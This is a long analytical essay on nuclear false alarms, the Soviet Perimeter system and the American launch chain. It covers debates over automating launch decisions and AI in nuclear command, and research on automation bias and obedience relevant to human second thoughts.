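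In the 1983 false alarm, sunlight reflected off clouds caused Soviet satellites to report five missile launches. An automated launcher that relied on the satellites alone would have retaliated, but one that also required radar confirmation would have held its fire even without Petrov.

### A real rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, officers at the Olenegorsk radar station in north-western Russia detected a multi-stage rocket rising off the Norwegian coast. Its altitude and range resembled those of a Trident II, an American submarine missile, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). Norwegian and American scientists had launched the rocket to study the northern lights. They had notified neighbouring countries, but the news never reached the radar crew.

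The sensors in this case correctly detected a large rocket, and a second radar would have confirmed it. The officers still needed to know where it was going and who had sent it. One missile was not a full attack, but they could imagine it as the start of one. The flight lasted about 20 minutes, and the alarm reached President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase, according to Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020). The officers could rule out an attack once the rocket had flown out over the sea and no others had followed.

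Estimates of the danger vary widely. A former CIA official called the alarm the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time, and suggested that somebody had perhaps wanted to test Russia. According to *'Somebody perhaps decided to test us'* (2026), many Russians took this for bravado meant to distract them from the war in Chechnya. The alarm certainly reached Russia's top leaders, but that doesn't establish that any of them came close to ordering a launch.

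An automatic system programmed to treat a single missile as an attack would have launched, but one programmed with Petrov's rule that nobody starts a war with a handful of missiles would have waited.

### Doubt and cross-checking

These stories usually serve to show that human judgement prevented a war. A machine could have done much of what the people did.

| Alarm | A machine that trusts the warning | A machine that also requires a different kind of sensor |
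|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | Launches | Waits, but could never launch, for lack of satellites |
| NORAD, 1979 | Launches | Waits, because satellites and radars see nothing |
| Chip, 1980 | Launches | Waits, for the same reason |
| Petrov, 1983 | Launches | Waits, because radars see nothing |
| Norway, 1995 | Launches if one missile is enough | Uncertain, because the rocket is real |

In three of the five cases, a simple rule about sensors would have been enough to catch the false alarm, and applying it takes no conscience or insight. Advocates of automation can fairly say that the cases support better cross-checking but don't show whether people or machines should do it.

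People still contributed something that the rule doesn't include. Somebody has to know which sources are independent. In 1980 the designers had set up SAC to act on a display that was downstream of the sensors, and SAC's staff thought to phone and ask. Petrov doubted the satellites because he knew how they had come into service, which is information the satellites could not transmit. Designers could add each of these checks afterwards, and they did add some after 1980, but only once somebody had noticed that the check was missing.

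All five cases also involve doubt about the warning. None shows someone who believed an attack was under way and still refused to retaliate. The best-known story about someone who did believe it is Robert Gates's account, quoted by the National Security Archive, of Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. An aide woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. A minute before he planned to phone the president, he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. The Archive placed this in November 1979 and Kimball (2019) places it in June 1980, so the details should be treated with caution. If it happened roughly like this, Brzezinski's wish to confirm the attack left time for the correction to arrive, but he had no second thoughts about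 retaliating.

A lesser-known alarm comes closer to Orlando's idea of the useful "user error". Early on 3 October 1979, a radar on the American west coast reported with high confidence that a submarine missile would land off Oregon. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, told Brzezinski that the duty officer should technically have called him, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs into a conference. The officers considered a conference but didn't start one at once. The missile was the spent rocket from the senators' list, but the delay would have been harmful in a real attack. In the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom wonders how to use the four or five minutes that remained.

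### What the five cases leave out

All five of these alarms ended without a launch, but five successes are weak evidence of a reliable process. If people failed on 45% of serious alarms, they would still get five right in a row about one time in twenty. The 147 possible threats that American officers assessed in 1979 and early 1980 are stronger evidence, since a failure rate above about 2% would probably have produced at least one failure, but most of those threats were easy to assess. And if a failure would leave nobody to write the history, survivors will find only successes in the record, whatever the true failure rate.

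Some false alarms remain secret or were never recorded. In 1987 Borning could not find out whether the Soviet warning system had ever produced a false alarm, although the one Petrov handled had happened four years earlier. Before June 1980 NORAD kept no record of false messages from its own computers, though its staff guessed there were two or three a year. Very little is public about alarms in the other nuclear states. The missing cases may include both routine errors and alarms more serious than any described here.

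The record also contains no real attack, so it can't show how often a doubtful officer would dismiss genuine missiles. People who have learned from hundreds of false alarms to distrust the screen are less likely to panic, but they are also easier to fool. Hart and Goldwater worried that an enemy could feed stray data into the system just before attacking, and that the staff might still be looking for the fault when the warheads arrived.

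People also caused some of these errors. Before the 1979 alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate computer to test its software but had not received the money. The 1995 alarm began with a notice that did not reach its intended recipients. In 1980 the sensors were correct from the start, but people kept the alarm going.

The worst human failure of the period came a few weeks before Petrov's alarm, when Soviet air defence shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a civilian airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace. Borning notes that the shootdown came more than two hours after the aircraft entered, just before it was back over international waters. The officers had far more time than any missile warning would give them, but they used it badly. Perhaps they felt they had to act before the plane escaped.

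Context can mislead people too. One night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American commanders in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down, and a Russian fleet leaving the Black Sea. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that the reports together might trigger NATO's war plan, a single massive nuclear attack. The jets turned out to be swans, and the other reports had harmless explanations. A machine that assessed each report separately might have rated the threat lower than a person who saw a pattern in them.

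Even a harmless response to a false alarm can prompt the other side to respond. In June 1980, a false alert led about 100 bomber crews to start their engines. Officials afterwards could not rule out that a future false alert would lead Soviet forces to raise their own readiness, which American officers would then see on working sensors. When a reporter asked an assistant defence secretary about this danger, he replied, "I'm going to duck that question."

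Podvig concludes from the events of 1980 that "having a human in the loop does not really guarantee anything". He thinks the design of the system and the assumptions behind its procedures matter more, and that if officers expect an attack at any minute, both their checklists and their judgement will reflect that. Hart and Goldwater usefully suggested keeping the officers who decide whether the country is under attack separate from those who would respond. The job of questioning an alarm would then fall to people who aren't responsible for saving the bombers.

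### Thompson's argument

Thompson wrote in the mid-1980s, when military planners hoped that expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, could judge missile warnings faster than officers. He argues that even if the hardware never breaks and the software does exactly what its specification requires, the system can still fail because the people who wrote the specification didn't foresee every situation.

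His example is a billing program that subtracts the units a customer has already paid for from the units used and bills the difference. This seemingly sound rule will send a bill for £0.00 to a customer who has used nothing new. Similarly, he argues, every computer monitoring the north-eastern power grid followed its specification during the 1965 blackout, and the grid collapsed because nobody had anticipated that combination of generator faults.

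When billing software makes a mistake, the office can apologise and change the rule. Most complex software becomes reliable in this way, through use, failure and repair. A launch-on-warning system can't, because its first serious failure may start a nuclear war. Simulation can't replace the missing experience, since the people who write it work from the same incomplete list of situations as the system's designers. Thompson concludes that a reliable automatic system for launch on warning will never be possible.

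The false alarms caused by the moon and the sunlit clouds fit this argument well. The one caused by the chip fits less well because the hardware broke, although testing the lines with a form of attack message was a design mistake of the kind he means. His point about correction also applies more widely than he suggests. A president who mistakes the moon for an attack and launches can't correct the mistake any more than a computer can, so the argument counts against launch on warning whoever decides. A person may still notice a situation that is not on the list, but the officers of June 1980 carried on with their checklists after they noticed one.

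Learning systems, which need no hand-written list, are now a good answer to the problem of telling rockets from clouds. A neural network trained on years of radar data would have processed many moonrises, even if nobody had thought of the moon. American satellites in 1980 already compared each heat signature with those of earlier Soviet launches, and by 2000, according to Forden and colleagues, Russia had more than 15 years of data on natural events that look like a launch.

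The reply fails when the task is to tell an attack from everything else, because no state has ever fired nuclear missiles at another and no sensor has recorded such an attack. Engineers would have to train the system on simulated attacks, and it would learn what the people who wrote the simulations expect an attack to look like. Thompson's objection to simulation then applies in a new form. The false attack of November 1979 was itself a simulation, and a network trained on similar ones would probably have identified it as a real attack with great confidence.

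A designer could instead train the system only on ordinary days, so that it flags anything unfamiliar. It might have flagged the clouds in Petrov's case, but it would also flag a real attack. The designer would still have to choose whether the system hands flagged cases to a person, which is a second-thought step, or treats them as attacks, which repeats the mistake at Thule.

Nobody has seen a nuclear missile attack, so Petrov had no examples to go on. He reasoned that an attacker would want to launch more than a few missiles. A current language model could probably produce the same argument, if only because so many people have written about Petrov. But the argument may sometimes be wrong, since a few missiles might be enough for a strike on the leadership. Engineers can test an officer or a model on plenty of false alarms, but without a real attack they can't find out whether either would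 wrongly dismiss one.

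## How existing launch systems use people

Perimeter, the system the Soviet Union built to retaliate after its leaders had died, avoids part of the problem of judging a missile warning. It responds to nuclear explosions, which are much harder to misidentify than missiles in flight. The drawback is that it can't act until warheads have landed.

### Perimeter, step by step

Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces who worked on Perimeter, described it to the journalist Nicholas Thompson (2009). The system is largely dormant until a senior official switches it on during a crisis. It then monitors a network of sensors for the ground shock, radiation and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.

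If the sensors detect an explosion, the system checks whether any communication link to the General Staff's war room still works. A working link suggests that somebody who can give orders is alive. In that case, the system shuts down if it detects no further signs of attack for some time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour. If no link works, the system transfers the authority to launch to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.

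The officers in the bunker would launch a few command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads and, as they fly over the country, broadcast launch codes to the surviving missiles. The United States kept similar rockets until 1991, but only to relay an order somebody had already given. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, describes the Soviet rockets in an interview in Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*. He says their silos could withstand about twice the blast pressure that ordinary missile silos could.

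Requiring several signs at once protects against some accidents. An earthquake could shake the ground and cut the telephone lines, but it would not produce radiation. When the interviewer asked Korobushin whether an earthquake could trigger the system, he replied only that it was switched off outside a crisis. But an accident during a crisis is the one to worry about, and a single bomb on the General Staff's headquarters might satisfy every condition.

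A leader could refuse to switch Perimeter on, but Yarynich thought that switching it on could also restrain a leader. A leader with an unconfirmed warning could activate the system and wait, confident that the country would retaliate even if he died. This is close to the delayed order discussed earlier, so a largely automatic system may have given Soviet leaders more room for second thoughts. Leonid Brezhnev, for one, might have welcomed it. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) includes a general's recollection of a 1972 exercise in which Brezhnev trembled when he had to push a button, and asked his defence minister whether it was definitely an exercise.

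The officers in the bunker could refuse too. Field (2019) says in *Strangelove redux* that there were three of them, though it is unclear whether one could have stopped the other two. Nicholas Thompson points out that such an officer would be alone underground with a checklist, surrounded by evidence that everyone he knew was dead. When asked what he would do there, Yarynich answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

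An officer in the bunker would have little reason to doubt the attack and would mainly have to decide whether retaliation was still worth carrying out. Nobody had to make that decision in any of the false alarms.

### How automatic it was

Witnesses disagree about whether these officers were part of the system. Korobushin said in December 1992 that a system called the Dead Hand was in place and would launch every remaining missile automatically, without anyone needing to push a button. Vitalii Kataev, a former adviser to the Communist Party's Central Committee, gave a similar account. According to *Dead Hand Revealed* (Rijmenants, 2010), he said that leaders first had to unblock a mechanism that prevented firing, after which the sensors controlled the command rockets. If they were right, nobody could refuse to launch once a leader had activated the system.

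Nine months after Korobushin's interview, the missile designer Viktor Surikov contradicted him. Surikov told Hines and colleagues that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger and that two senior officials had approved it. But he said Marshal Sergei Akhromeev had rejected it on Korobushin's advice, so it "was never realized".

Surikov seems more credible, because he had little reason to deny that the army had adopted his own design, and his account fits Yarynich's. Korobushin may have been describing the design as though it existed, or he may have wanted Americans to believe in it. Kataev was in the room for Korobushin's interview, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The interviewers wrote up Korobushin's and Surikov's answers from notes, so some of the contradiction could come from errors in the write-up. Blair (1993) referred to Russia's "automatic launching",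 but he later called the system semi-automatic. The Soviet Union probably considered a fully automatic version but built one that left the last step to officers.

Perimeter's present state is even less certain. Nicholas Thompson told ABC News, in *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, that it was still in place but "on lower alert", and the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was operational. Viktor Yesin, who held a senior post in those forces in the 1990s, said in 2018 that it had been improved, but warned that it might stop being effective once the United States left the treaty banning medium-range missiles. These claims come from Russian officers or people who interviewed them. No independent public source confirms which sensors the system uses now or whether officers still sit in the bunker.

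Perimeter was only a backup to the ordinary Soviet procedure. According to Korobushin, officers following that procedure treated an attack as confirmed once radar had established the missiles' course, about 14 minutes before the first impact. The leadership could then take more than ten minutes to decide, because an order reached every launch site in 13 seconds and the missiles could be ready in 60.

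Korobushin also says that the designers' main aim was to launch as soon as they detected an attack. That is hard to reconcile with Podvig's view that the Soviet Union planned to absorb an attack first. Surikov says instead that the preferred plan was to strike first in a crisis, because knowledgeable leaders did not trust their own system to survive an attack. Podvig may still be right, since a state can build the means to launch on warning without intending to rely on it, but these interviews weaken his case.

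### The American chain

Only the president can order an American nuclear launch, and nobody else has to agree. To confirm who is speaking, a senior officer at the Pentagon reads out a challenge, and the president answers with the matching code from a card that he or she is supposed to carry at all times. No part of the exchange tests whether the president is panicking or has misunderstood the warning.

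Pentagon staff turn the president's choice into a short coded message. It identifies the attack plan and launch time and includes the codes that unlock the weapons. Missile crews compare part of the message with codes they keep in a safe, and if the two match, the order is valid.

Two officers work in each underground launch centre. Both have to check the launch message and turn their launch switches at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. On a submarine, the message also contains the combination to a safe holding a key that the captain needs in order to fire.

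The coded locks prevent a crew from launching without a code from outside, but a lock that fails to open would stop a valid launch. According to Blair, Strategic Air Command at one time set the missiles' unlock codes to all zeros to avoid delay. The Air Force has denied this.

| System | Step | Who or what does it | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Warning conference | Officers and advisers | Whether the attack is real, and sometimes whether to respond |
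| United States | Choice of response | President | Whether a launch is wise |
| United States | Challenge and reply | Pentagon officer | Whether the speaker is the president |
| United States | Checking the message | Crews | Whether the order is authentic |
| United States | Coded lock | Equipment | Whether the crew has the right code |
| United States | Turning two switches | Crews | Whether one person is acting alone |
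| Perimeter | Switching on | Leader | Whether the crisis justifies delegating the decision |
| Perimeter | Sensors | Machine | Whether nuclear weapons have exploded |
| Perimeter | Link test | Machine | Whether anyone can still give orders |
| Perimeter | Launching command rockets | Bunker officers | Nothing formally, though they can refuse |

After the president has spoken, every remaining American step tests whether the order is genuine. A crew can establish that the president really sent it, but the message contains nothing about why, so they have almost no basis for judging whether it is wise. (Harold Hering, an Air Force major who asked during missile training how he could know that an order came from a sane president, belongs to the moral argument.)

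The crews could still refuse, but the missiles can be launched even if most of them do. Five launch centres control each squadron of fifty missiles, and commands from any two are enough to fire. At least four of the five crews would therefore have to refuse to keep the missiles in their silos. If each crew had a 50% chance of refusing, independently of the others, four or more would do so about 19% of the time. If each had a 20% chance, it would happen less than 1% of the time. Real crews might all doubt an order for the same reason, such as its arrival on a quiet day, which would make a joint refusal more likely. But an aircraft can also send launch commands to the silos if the centres on the ground are out of action.

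If one American missile crew refused to launch, it would probably change nothing, while a refusal in Perimeter's bunker might prevent the whole retaliation. This makes the American system better protected against one person's error or cowardice, but it also means the system makes poor use of one person's good judgement.

The United States has also prepared for decapitation by giving authority to more people. Blair calls this the American version of the doomsday machine, with "less technical gadgetry". Commanders have traditionally had the authority to order retaliation if they lose contact with the national leadership and see signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Perimeter checks for nearly the same conditions, but in the American system officers do the checking. Hays describes one such officer, who flies aboard an airborne command post with a staff of about twenty and can direct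 nuclear operations under classified procedures. That officer can argue with other people and may still reach someone by radio, so a second-thought step could draw on more information and advice than a checklist in a bunker provides.

### The case for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), two American deterrence specialists, suggested in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that a machine might have to take over the launch itself. Their argument starts from warning time, which submarine-launched missiles had already cut to about 15 minutes. They quote an engineer at RAND who thinks a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might leave six minutes from launch to impact. Stealthy cruise missiles could arrive undetected and destroy parts of the command system before the main attack. They write that a president may have "at most, six minutes"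 to decide.

They consider three responses that don't need AI. The United States could build forces that would survive a surprise attack, such as mobile missiles. It could strike first if intelligence showed an attack was coming. Or it could station missiles close to its adversaries to put them under the same time pressure and get them to negotiate.

Their fourth option is an AI system that would detect an attack, select a response the president had approved in advance and direct the launch. Perimeter waits for explosions and a dead communication link, but this system would act on its own assessment of incoming missiles. All the human judgement would come before the attack, perhaps years before, when nobody could know the circumstances.

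Lowther and McGiffin are more hesitant in the article than in its title. They admit that AI has had many failures, and that no program can learn from repeated nuclear wars as a Go program learns from repeated games. They also say they mainly want the problem of short warning to be taken seriously, whichever option the country chooses.

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, denies that the problem is new. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle follows an unpredictable path, but over a long distance it is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it gives leaders more time. The president might not know where the vehicles would land but would probably know how many were coming. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, threatens coastal targets and can't reach Strategic Command in Nebraska. Cruise missiles from submarines could hit Washington with little warning, but O'Brien says they have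 been able to for decades.

Lowther and McGiffin also don't resolve the problem of stealthy missiles. An AI can't respond to an attack that the sensors have missed, however quickly it decides. Waiting for explosions, as Perimeter does, would work better against such missiles than the system they propose. Their case is stronger for attacks that the sensors detect but that arrive before the president can act.

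O'Brien also doubts that a launch system's data would be reliable. An enemy would have good reason to feed false information to American sensors before a war and to attack the sensors once it began. A Go program always receives the true position of the stones, but a launch system might be unable to distinguish real data from false. He concedes that people would struggle with this too.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz told Field that extra speed matters less because the United States has secure submarines and could retaliate whatever happened. Lowther and McGiffin object that relying on a second strike means absorbing a first one and accepting many American deaths. But launching at once would not save those people. Their stronger objection is that the first strike might kill the country's leaders.

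For that danger, O'Brien prefers mobile command posts, an Air Force One that can refuel in the air, and letters of last resort. In Britain, the prime minister writes these letters to tell submarine commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed. They solve much the same problem as a dead hand but leave a person to carry out the instruction, and the crew of an undetected submarine can take days to establish what has happened. Lowther and McGiffin's own first option, forces that can survive a surprise attack, also leaves time for this, so short warning does not by itself require automated launch.

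### What the US military wants from AI

American commanders say they don't want such a machine. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara told an Air Force symposium in 2025 that "there will always be a human making the decision" and that the human would be the president, according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). The officers want AI in the steps before and after that decision, where it could weaken a step that allows second thoughts even if no one removes that step.

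Message routing looks like the least worrying use of AI. Major General Ty Neuman, who handled planning for the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, wants AI to find the fastest and most secure path for orders from the leadership to the forces. He says a human operator won't be able to tell which of many paths an enemy has compromised. The software would not need to judge or alter the order, and it could route a cancellation just as well. But faster delivery leaves less time for a cancellation to catch up with the order, so how much the software helps with second thoughts depends on how quickly somebody decides to cancel.

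Using AI for maintenance may help more than it harms. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force told the symposium that AI could find trends in past data and predict when equipment needed attention. In June 1980, a failing communications chip produced false missile warnings. A program that detected the fault beforehand would have prevented them, although it is hard to say whether the chip gave any early sign of failing.

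Data fusion, in which software combines readings from many sensors into one picture, has larger benefits and larger risks. O'Brien illustrates the benefits with a case from 1962. American intelligence had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship loading at a nuclear storage site and later unloading in Cuba, but analysts did not connect them until January 1963. Meanwhile, American leaders were planning to bomb and invade the island without knowing what those photographs implied about the warheads there. Software that connected the photographs in time would have given them a very good reason for second thoughts.

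Hays describes future systems in which AI would combine American and allied radars with satellites, assign tracking among them and reduce false alarms. The risk is that officers would see only the combined result. People recognized the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 by comparing the display with data from the satellites and radars that fed it. If the software has already merged those sources, an officer cannot tell whether two sensors agree or the program has filled a gap in one with an estimate from the other. The system could keep the separate readings available, and it would probably need to, because requiring two kinds of sensor is much less useful if nobody can check that the requirement has been met.

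Decision support comes closest to the president. In November 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said that if a president told him what he wanted done, Cotton would have to ask for a couple of hours to work out how. He wanted to be able to return with options in a couple of minutes. He was talking about planning, not about a missile attack already under way, when two hours are never available. But those hours also give people an unofficial chance for second thoughts. While the staff work out how to carry out a president's idea, they may discover what it would destroy, advisers may object, and the president may calm down. If software produces the plan in minutes, it removes this delay, which nobody designed as a safeguard, even though the president still approves the launch as before.

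Neuman was unusually direct about what people would still do. He said AI is only as good as its data, so a person has to be in the loop, but that person "should really just be" there to make sure the transmitted data are right. The person would check accuracy, as the crew does with a launch code, and would not judge whether to act. Checking accuracy may also be difficult. Neuman wants AI partly because there will be too much data for people to process in time, so an officer could confirm the output only by trusting the software or by comparing it with a slower, separate source.

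Rose called for robust testing of the AI before anyone relies on it. The officers who are supposed to catch its mistakes also need testing, for example in exercises where the fused picture contains a planted fault that they can find only by checking the separate sensor readings.

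## Experiments on whether people and language models hold back

A second-thought step is useful only if the person responsible for it thinks again. Exercises with planted faults would test this directly, but most public evidence is less direct. Researchers have tested how students, cadets and members of the public respond to a simulated missile attack, bad advice from a machine, or instructions to hurt somebody. They have also had language models lead nuclear-armed states in war games to see whether they would hold back by themselves.

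### Fifteen minutes in a headset

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg (IFSH), built a virtual-reality simulation called The Nuclear Biscuit. The "biscuit" is the card with the president's codes. A participant sits behind the desk in the Oval Office as warning systems report missiles heading for the United States. According to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*, the participant has 15 minutes to respond, and the retaliatory strikes available would kill between 5 and 45 million people. In *'15 minutes to save the world'*, Borger (2021) describes trying the simulation in a Washington hotel, where he struggled to concentrate on the three sheets of options while people shouted at him from the screens and through his earpiece.

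Weiner and Kütt ran the study from September to December 2021 with Princeton students and Washington policy professionals, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. Kütt told Borger that most participants picked an option that escalated the conflict and very few chose not to respond. In a seminar abstract for the program, the researchers describe one experiment and two controlled observations, and doubt that any president would decide as rationally as US policy assumes. They later deposited transcripts of the sessions and interviews as *Nuclear Biscuit* (2025). Their summaries give no sample size or percentages, so the size of the majority is unclear.

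The menu of options may explain part of the result. All three sheets in front of Borger described a nuclear strike, so a participant who wanted to wait had to reject all of them. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) describes how an option that people would otherwise find unacceptable can look attractive beside another. Killing five million people may look restrained beside killing 45 million. Weiner, Kütt, the psychologist Paul Slovic and others have since written a manuscript on how the set of options affects nuclear decisions. *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* (Slovic, 2026) lists it among Slovic's work. If the effect is strong, adding a fourth sheet for riding out the attack would be a very easy way to encourage second thoughts.

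Many people will approve a nuclear strike even without a headset or a countdown. In a 2017 survey by the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, about 56% would approve a strike that killed 100,000 Iranians to save 20,000 American troops, according to Scientific American. Support fell only to about 48% when the strike would kill two million, so more time might not have made Weiner and Kütt's participants much more cautious.

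### Following a machine's advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment on a task closer to Petrov's, deciding whether to trust a machine's identification. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of ten or seven seconds. In most of these rounds, they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

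Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, people who knew least about AI switched about 20% of the time, those with a moderate background in it 25%, and those who knew most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the higher rate in the middle group to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. If they are right, a short introduction to AI could make officers trust it too much.

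But some of the advice was correct, so switching did not always show automation bias. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct out of five practice rounds, when guessing would have given 2.5, and it is reasonable for someone who is almost guessing to take advice. People who got every practice round right switched on an AI's advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right, so being good at the task seems to give some protection against automation bias.

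In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier public sample who had attended university and were aged 25 or under. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice.

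The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of those rounds, and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right and couldn't mislead anyone. When the AI was wrong, the researchers' statistical model gives 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public. Kahn and her co-authors think military training and education about AI may explain the difference, but they say they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft, getting 77% of practice rounds right compared with the public's 52%, but the gap in switching remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

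Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, a sign of algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust a machine less than its record warrants. This figure may be misleading, because the analysis probably includes rounds it was meant to exclude. They say they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 702 people playing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in about 45% of them, would produce only about 1,580 rounds with advice, and the analysis uses 1,592. It therefore probably includes rounds in which the participant had agreed with the AI from the start. A participant who kept a correct answer in one of those rounds would be counted as rejecting correct advice. If so, people were less averse to the AI than the 45% figure implies, and they abandoned correct answers after AI advice more often than the published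 rates imply.

People sometimes reject good advice from machines. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, believed it was something else. In 2003 an automated aid's error and an organisational practice of defaulting to the automatic settings contributed to two accidents with American Patriot missiles, which killed three people. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses Army and Navy air defence as one of its case studies and recommends better training, design and procedures. A second-thought step would help people catch machine errors like those of 2003, but it would also give them an opportunity to reject correct information, as the Vincennes crew did.

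### Time to think

An interface can make people think before they accept a machine's advice. Researchers call this cognitive forcing. The term comes from medicine, where it covers checklists and similar rules that stop doctors from settling on the first diagnosis that comes to mind.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three ways of presenting an AI's suggestions, with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose an ingredient to replace so that the meal would contain less carbohydrate. A simulated AI made suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants had to ask for the suggestion in one version, answer before seeing it in another, and wait for it in the third. They accepted wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when they were simply shown the suggestion and an explanation, but they still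 accepted some. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them best, so a military that chose its software by asking officers what they liked could easily choose a less protective design.

The aircraft experiments also made participants give their own answer first. An officer looking at a fused picture of satellite and radar data sees the software's conclusion before forming their own, so automation bias in a real warning centre could be worse than 8% or 18%. A designer could fix this at the assessment stage by showing officers the raw readings and recording their judgement before revealing the software's.

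Waiting helped in the meal experiment partly because participants could spend the time studying the photograph. Officers in a fixed waiting period would also need something to study for the wait to help in this way. In the aircraft study, people switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds both hid more of the aircraft and changed the time limit, so the result can't show how much of the difference came from the time limit.

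### Something independent to check

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti which found that the best protection comes from designs that make people question a machine's output and verify it independently. If the machine's explanations are too simple or too hard to follow, people may trust it more than they should, especially if they know little about AI.

In the aircraft experiment's easier rounds, participants could check three features of the wings and tail against a guide. SAC's officers similarly checked their display against another source in 1980 when they phoned NORAD. If they had asked the display computer why it showed 200 missiles, it could only have repeated the faulty count.

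Even when contradictory evidence is easy to reach, some people accept a machine's output without looking at that evidence, and others look at it but still follow the machine. Showing separate sensor readings should help the first group, but the second may need a colleague or a rule that makes it easier to overrule the machine. SAC's staff seem to have behaved like the second group during the repeat alarm of June 1980.

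### Permission to disagree

Stanley Milgram ran the best-known experiments on refusal at Yale in the early 1960s. In the version he published in 1963, 40 men believed they were giving electric shocks to another participant for wrong answers in a memory test. The shocks rose in 15-volt steps to 450 volts, but they were fake and the other man was an actor. If a participant hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on, and in the last of four scripted instructions told him he had no other choice. Twenty-six of the 40 went to 450 volts. Any of them could have left, so being formally able to refuse had less effect than one might expect.

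Milgram's later variations are more useful for designing a second-thought step. When the experimenter gave instructions by telephone, about a fifth of participants continued to the strongest shock. Four of 40 did so when two supposed fellow participants refused to continue, and none did when two experimenters openly disagreed about whether to carry on. People seem to find it much easier to refuse after somebody else has objected, or when the people in charge disagree. A launch procedure could use this by requiring one adviser to argue that the warning is false.

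Milgram's experiments have serious problems. The psychologists Martin Orne and Charles Holland argued in 1968 that many participants probably realised the shocks were fake, because they would not expect a university to let someone die in its laboratory. The psychologist Gina Perry later found from the recordings that the experimenter often departed from his script and kept pressing people who had tried to stop. Perry and several colleagues analysed an unpublished study from Milgram's archive and found that participants who believed the shocks were real were more likely to refuse to continue. The 65% obedience rate may therefore overstate how many people would really hurt a stranger on instruction.

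In 2009 Jerry Burger repeated the opening part of Milgram's experiment, stopping at 150 volts, where the actor first demands to be released. About 70% of participants were prepared to continue, compared with 82.5% at the same point in a similar version of Milgram's. This suggests that the effect is real, but because Burger stopped early to protect his participants, we can't tell how many would have gone to the end.

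Researchers also disagree about why people continued. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that participants believed in the research and wanted to help, rather than simply obeying. The last scripted instruction, which sounded most like an order, was the least effective at getting them to continue. If Haslam and Reicher are right, that would be worrying in a launch centre, because permission to refuse helps an officer who has doubts but has no effect on one who thinks firing is right.

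NTI's *Risky Business* includes a proposal to require presidents to consult their cabinet, military advisers and the National Security Council before using nuclear weapons when the decision is not urgent. This would give those consulted a chance to object. The requirement would not apply during an incoming attack, when there may be no time to gather them, so any objection would have to come from the officers already on the call.

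### What volunteers cannot show about a leader

None of these participants faced a real attack. A student in a headset knows that nobody will die, which could make launching easier. The student may also assume that the researchers built a nuclear simulation to see some launches. A real president would be frightened, perhaps for his or her family as well as the country. That fear might make the president more cautious or angrier, and experiments haven't shown which. The president would also know the advisers on the line and might have rehearsed the procedure with them.

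Washington professionals know more about nuclear policy than students do, but few have been responsible for a decision of this size. Horowitz and Kahn defend testing members of the general public partly because relatively junior personnel would be the ones identifying aircraft. That is a reasonable defence for their task, but it doesn't apply to the president's decision.

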